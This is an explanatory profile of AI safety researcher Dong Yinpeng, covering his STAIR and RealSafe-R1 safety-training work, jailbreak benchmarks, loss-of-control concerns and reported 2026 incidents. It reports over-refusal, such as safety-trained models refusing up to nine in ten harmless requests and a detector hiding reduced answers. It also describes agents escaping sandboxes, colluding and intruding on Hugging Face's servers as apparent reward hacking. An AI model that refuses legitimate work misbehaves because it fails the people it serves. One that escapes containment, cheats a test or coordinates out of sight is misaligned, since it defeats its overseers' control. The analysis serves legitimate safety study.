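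The comparison somewhat favours STAIR, because its first stage used answers rewritten by the much stronger GPT-4o, while the imitation and DPO baselines used the ordinary ones. This may explain part of the gain in helpfulness, much of which appeared before the search began. It can't easily explain the later rise in jailbreak resistance from 0.65 to 0.88, which came from training on data the model generated itself.

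The group also trained a second model on the search trees to compare partial answers, and used it to keep the most promising ones as Llama generated text. This raised the jailbreak score to 0.94, the same as Claude 3.5, the best commercial model in the comparison. Tsinghua's description of STAIR as reaching the highest security level of commercial models was true of one benchmark in early 2025, and only with the extra search. Without it, STAIR scored below both Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. Dong acknowledges that a model takes longer to reason than to decide immediately whether to answer or refuse, but thinks the delay matters less if people use reasoning models anyway.

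When DeepTech asked whether his team was the first to apply reasoning to safety, Dong said it was among the first, and the earliest by publication. OpenAI had released *Deliberative Alignment*, which trains reasoning models to consult written safety policies, in December 2024. STAIR followed as a preprint in February 2025 and cites OpenAI's paper as concurrent work. Dong's claim to be the earliest could therefore hold only if "publication" means acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue, which for STAIR was ICML 2025.

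OpenAI started from a model that already reasoned well, whereas STAIR teaches an ordinary chatbot to reason. When the group tried to reproduce OpenAI's method on a small reasoning model, the resulting model scored 0.58 and 0.59 under the two jailbreak attacks, well below STAIR. But the reproduction left out reinforcement learning, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's own version.

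Later studies found limits to how much reasoning improves safety. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that small open models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer, but found that longer reasoning makes them less robust if the attacker can read it. This matters for STAIR because its safety scores cover only the final answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, which supports combining it with safety training, as STAIR does.

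### RealSafe-R1 and DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with smaller "distilled" models trained on R1's output. Anyone could download and retrain the models, and they were easy to misuse. In the STAIR paper's tests, R1 scored 0.31 against jailbreaks, the lowest of the commercial models.

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noticed that R1 often mentioned the risks of a request in its reasoning and then complied. They concluded that it could recognise harm but had not learned how to respond to it. They first gave it written safety policies, as OpenAI had done, but R1 sometimes got around them by assigning a harmful request to a more lenient category. They then gave it only clearly harmful requests and told it to refuse if it found an obvious risk. They kept the 15,000 responses that ended in a clear refusal and used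 these to train five distilled models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The largest model's score for harmful compliance fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under one jailbreak attack and from 0.61 to 0.10 under another. According to the paper, reasoning ability was preserved, and the average over five general tests stayed level or rose. But one of those tests measures truthfulness, on which every model improved. The average over the other four, which cover mathematics, science and programming, fell by one or two points at four of the five model sizes. These drops are small and may be partly due to chance, because one of the tests has only 30 problems.

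The models paid more heavily in needless refusals. XSTest includes 250 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. These are the shares that each model refused outright:

| Model size (parameters) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18.0% | 72.0% |
| 7 billion | 8.4% | 88.8% |
| 8 billion | 6.8% | 35.6% |
| 14 billion | 4.8% | 23.6% |
| 32 billion | 4.8% | 18.8% |

Zhang and colleagues call this a "slight increase", which is hard to accept when the 7-billion-parameter model refused nearly nine in ten harmless requests. The likely cause is the training data, which contained only harmful requests answered with refusals. It had no examples of considering a possible risk and concluding that there was none.

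Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, found that RealSafe-R1 averaged 97% for safety over two tests but refused 65% of harmless requests. On their combined measure of safety and willingness to answer, it came last of seven models, behind even the distilled model without safety training. Their own method, which also trains on harmless requests, refused 22% of them and was almost as safe. They were promoting a competing method, but the high refusal rate they found for RealSafe-R1 agrees with the figures that Dong's group published.

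Tsinghua says that the STAIR method has been "applied to the safety alignment of DeepSeek-R1", and DeepTech says much the same, but there is no good evidence that DeepSeek itself adopted the method. R1 came out about two weeks before the STAIR preprint. In its safety statement, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, says that a separate risk control system improves it, and mentions no outside training method. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's behaviour, says that R1 had not undergone extensive safety training.

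The claim therefore most probably refers to RealSafe-R1, in which Dong's group retrained models that DeepSeek had released. Even then, "applied" overstates the connection, because RealSafe-R1 borrowed STAIR's general idea and its approach to collecting prompts, but not its tree search, reward or preference training. RealSafe-R1 also did not retrain the full 671-billion-parameter R1. Sun and colleagues, who trained the full model for safety in 2026, knew of no earlier safety training on a reasoning model of that size.

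Researchers are still trying to get rid of the alignment tax. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that training DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter distilled model simply to refuse raised its needless refusals from 0.4% to 50% and cut its average reasoning score from 67.7 to 62.9. Their method, which separately rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, kept needless refusals at 0.4% and the reasoning score at 67.9, so the tax seems to depend heavily on how the training is done. Neither they nor Sun and colleagues included STAIR in their main comparisons, and STAIR's scores still come from the group's own tests.

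Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. A model trained to copy fixed examples of reasoning has to write its own in use, and small early departures can lead it far from anything it saw in training. This objection applies more to RealSafe-R1 than to STAIR, whose later rounds reduce the problem by training the model on reasoning it generated itself.

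### Benchmarks and agents

Dong told DeepTech that in 2023 and 2024 the field focused mainly on content safety, meaning whether a model's output is harmful or otherwise unacceptable. Two of his group's benchmarks date from this period, MultiTrust for multimodal models and T2VSafetyBench for video generators. Tsinghua calls each the first of its kind. DeceptionBench (2025) instead tests whether models behave deceptively in realistic situations.

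The group also continued to develop attacks. Dong's publication list includes 2024 and 2025 papers on jailbreaking language models and a 2025 paper on finding failures in image generators. Another 2025 paper deals with the tendency of reasoning models to produce more reasoning than a problem requires.

Dong says his group has increasingly studied agents since 2025. Agents are systems in which a language model uses tools and carries out tasks. An agent can make a change that nobody can reverse, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if someone acts on it. The group is also studying whether more capable models might deceive people or escape human control. Dong's list of papers ends in 2025 and includes no title about the safety of tool-using agents. DeceptionBench is the paper on it closest to this newer work.

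## What he says about AI risk

The main source for Dong's views on AI risk is his interview with DeepTech深科技, published on 24 July 2026, soon after he returned from the ICML conference. DeepTech edited the conversation, so the wording may not always be his. For instance, the introduction quotes him in a single sentence calling an Anthropic safeguard a compromise with very obvious limits, but the two halves of that sentence appear in separate paragraphs of the interview.

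### How he entered the field

Dong says he began working on adversarial examples around the end of 2016, when he was about to start his doctorate. He happened to hear at a research group meeting how easily they misled networks that were otherwise very accurate at recognising images and faces. Most researchers then assumed that these networks worked much as people do, because their design loosely imitates the connections between neurons. Adversarial examples suggested a systematic difference between the two, which made Dong curious. He says he didn't think of it as a safety problem at the time.

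His early papers fit this account, since the first ones on adversarial examples also used such examples to study how networks work internally. His claim that the topic was obscure is harder to accept. When DeepTech called it unpopular, he replied that an unpopular topic is one people know about but choose not to work on, and that nobody knew about this one. That may have been true of the people around him, but by 2017 the topic was popular enough to fill Google Brain's competition. He also says AI safety has been the main thread of his research throughout, which describes his later work better than his early work.

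Dong divides his research into four phases. From 2017 to about 2020, he worked on basic theory and algorithms for generating adversarial examples efficiently, defending against them and evaluating models. From 2020 to 2022, he concentrated on practical uses such as face recognition and self-driving cars, because he thought researchers knew by then which approaches worked. His group attacked and evaluated real systems in these areas and repaired their weaknesses. With the rise of large models, he turned to the safety of their outputs, and since 2025 he has moved on to agents and the dangers of more capable models.

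The phases overlap and differ mainly in emphasis. Dong had already attacked a working face recognition system in 2019. His homepage lists 18 papers from 2024, and 11 of them are still mainly about fooling or protecting systems that recognise images and three-dimensional objects. He says algorithms had largely converged by the second phase, but his group later proposed a new kind of defence, the diffusion classifier, in 2023.

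### Why he did not expect size to bring robustness

Dong's years of work on image classifiers led him to think that large models, which share the statistical basis of small ones, are not necessarily more robust. He told DeepTech that his group took only a few days in 2023 to find that its newest attack worked on commercial chatbots, a result that surprised many other researchers.

He gives a similar reason for thinking that text and images have the same underlying weakness. The model receives both as a very large set of numbers and converts them through many simple operations into a prediction. An image classifier predicts a label, and a language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. At some point in that conversion, certain kinds of noise can make the prediction very wrong.

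A simple linear score shows why the number of inputs matters. Suppose a model multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by

ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If a linear model's weights average 0.01 in absolute size, changing every input by 1 can move the score by about 1,505, compared with 1 for a model with 100 inputs. Real networks aren't linear, but the fast gradient sign method exploits the same effect. Words can't be changed by such tiny amounts, so text is harder to attack this way, but that doesn't make language models safe.

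The argument from statistics only gives a good reason not to assume that robustness will appear by itself as models grow, and Dong claims no more than that. Two models can share a statistical basis and still differ greatly in how often an attack succeeds. Experiments are needed to measure how much size helps, and the Bard study did not settle the question.

### Safety and capability

DeepTech asked whether the trade-off between safety and capability was now the biggest problem in large-model safety. Dong didn't say whether it was, but he said that researchers ultimately want to develop models' capabilities, up to artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level ability across most tasks) or even superintelligence, and that greater capability also magnifies the risks. For commercial models, he thinks the central difficulty is that the boundaries of safety and capability are hard to define.

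His example was Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 together with Mythos 5. According to DeepTech, Anthropic soon withdrew both models over a dispute about a jailbreak technique and restored access after 19 days, though Mythos 5 remained restricted to vetted American institutions. Users also complained that Fable 5 gave up too much performance for safety and "secretly" reduced its abilities on sensitive subjects.

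Dong says that Fable 5 automatically falls back to a lower level of capability when a detector finds a question about a sensitive field. As an outsider, he is guessing at Anthropic's reasons, but he believes the company had held the model back partly from fear of misuse. He also believes it released Fable 5 without having found a good way to prevent misuse while keeping the model's full abilities. He says the detector mistakes many legitimate questions for dangerous ones, including ordinary questions about AI algorithms and biology. He adds that some people can get around it, so nobody can guarantee that the whole system is reliable.

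Dong gave no error rates, but even an accurate detector could cause this problem. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 99 harmful ones and 999 legitimate ones, or about ten false alarms for each harmful request caught. A stricter threshold for flagging would reduce the false alarms but let more harmful requests through.

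RealSafe-R1, his group's safety-trained version of DeepSeek's small models, also refused many harmless requests. Unlike a refusal, a fallback still gives users with legitimate questions an answer. But if the drop in quality is hidden, they may rely on a worse answer without knowing it, and Dong's reply did not address that part of the complaint.

### Frontier risk and loss of control

At ICML 2026, Dong gave a talk at the Alignment Workshop about what he calls frontier risk. He uses the term for new dangers that emerge once AI reaches a certain level of capability, whether they have already appeared or may appear later. The term separates these dangers from older problems such as adversarial examples, which affect weak and strong models alike.

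The frontier risk he described in most detail is loss of control. He defines it as a situation in which neither people nor safeguards such as monitoring systems have any control over what a model does, and from which it is very hard to recover. A model that breaks a rule and then stops when someone intervenes would not meet this definition. His group wants to study the problem before it happens, and he listed several questions:

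- In what circumstances would a model escape control?
- What abilities would it need?
- Could anyone detect it afterwards?
- If a model noticed that people were monitoring it, would it try to evade them?

The last question also affects how much researchers can trust their answers to the others, because a model that behaves well only when it detects monitoring could pass a test and still be dangerous in use.

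Dong connected these concerns with researchers' growing discussion of AI that improves itself, which he had noticed both at the conference and in the months before it. He thought progress could be fast and could extend to automating scientific research and industrial development. His group is particularly concerned with whether new risks will emerge once AI training and development run by themselves.

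In a July 2026 interview, Dong said he saw no sign of complete loss of control in frontier models. He thought some early phenomena deserved study, and named deception (the subject of his group's DeceptionBench) and the first traces of self-awareness. DeepTech's introduction is less cautious than his comments in the interview. It presents the message of his talk as being that the biggest safety problem has shifted from people using AI for attacks to AI "learning to actively deceive people".

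Self-awareness is the less clear of his two examples, because he didn't explain what he meant. Researchers can measure whether a model registers that it is an AI system under test, but a model can do this without having any conscious experience. Hu Naying, who works on AI safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, draws a related distinction in 新华网's *AI越界警示* (2026), written in October after a series of incidents with AI agents. Hu argued that behaviour resembling deception can do real harm but does not prove that a model has intentions like a person's. Hu agreed with Dong's general assessment, finding that the incidents did not show AI to be generally out of control, but did show that safeguards were lagging behind capability.

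### The Hugging Face intrusion

Two days before the interview came out, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Qiushi's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, retells the company's first account. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws. It had lowered their safety restrictions to measure their full ability, but still barred them from direct internet access. The models used a vulnerability to escape their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and then found a way into its servers.

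DeepTech mentions another case, which OpenAI reported on 20 July. An experimental model that had settled a nearly 80-year-old mathematical conjecture spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then submitted unauthorised code on GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment.

Dong interpreted the Hugging Face intrusion as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. The reward is only a measurable substitute for what the developers want, so a model can sometimes earn it by doing something they don't want. In Dong's view, the model was trying to complete the test and earn a higher reward, so it treated the sandbox and access controls as obstacles and chose an unauthorised way around them.

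A rule against stealing answers affects a score-seeking model only if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a model has a 40% chance of getting it through honest work and a 90% chance of getting it by stealing. If only the answer counts, stealing has the higher expected score, 0.9 against 0.4. If stealing also carries a 50% chance of being caught and losing 2 points, its expected score falls to 0.9 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.1, and honest work becomes the better choice.

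The security training company PentesterLab (2026) also called the incident a clear example of reward hacking, in which the agent stole the answers instead of solving the problems. According to Qiushi, OpenAI's explanation was that the agents were too fixed on a single goal. In a commentary for 新华网, Hu writes that such a fixation might arise if training and evaluation reward completed tasks but put few limits on how a model completes them, which may teach the model to exploit loopholes.

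The term "reward hacking" is an awkward fit because the intrusion happened during an evaluation, which normally measures a model without rewarding it. The models were therefore probably acting on a habit from earlier training or pursuing the goal in their instructions. Either would fit the broad meaning of the term, but a bad habit needs better training, while badly chosen instructions could be fixed by rewriting the task. Neither explains why the sandbox failed. Hu points out that telling a model not to go online does not replace cutting off the network, and that software flaws and configuration errors can let a test reach real systems.

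Later reports describe a much larger event than the first account suggested. According to an official OpenAI report cited in DoNews' *智能体越权攻击事件层出不穷，全球AI安全厂商实力大比拼* (September 2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other made contact through unauthorised channels and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in the intrusion, which lasted about two and a half days. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and gained full administrator rights on at least one. 钛媒体's *AI入侵危机的安全深思*, from the same month, gives matching figures for the agents and messages but attributes them to an independent investigation, so it is unclear who first established them.

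The new details are compatible with Dong's explanation, since hundreds of agents with the same task could all gain from the same stolen answers. Reward hacking explains why an agent would cheat, but it does little to explain how agents that were supposed to work separately came to cooperate. That cooperation matters for loss of control because a safeguard designed to contain one agent may fail against many that share what they find. The intrusion was still not a complete loss of control as Dong defines it, because it ended within days and investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents had done.
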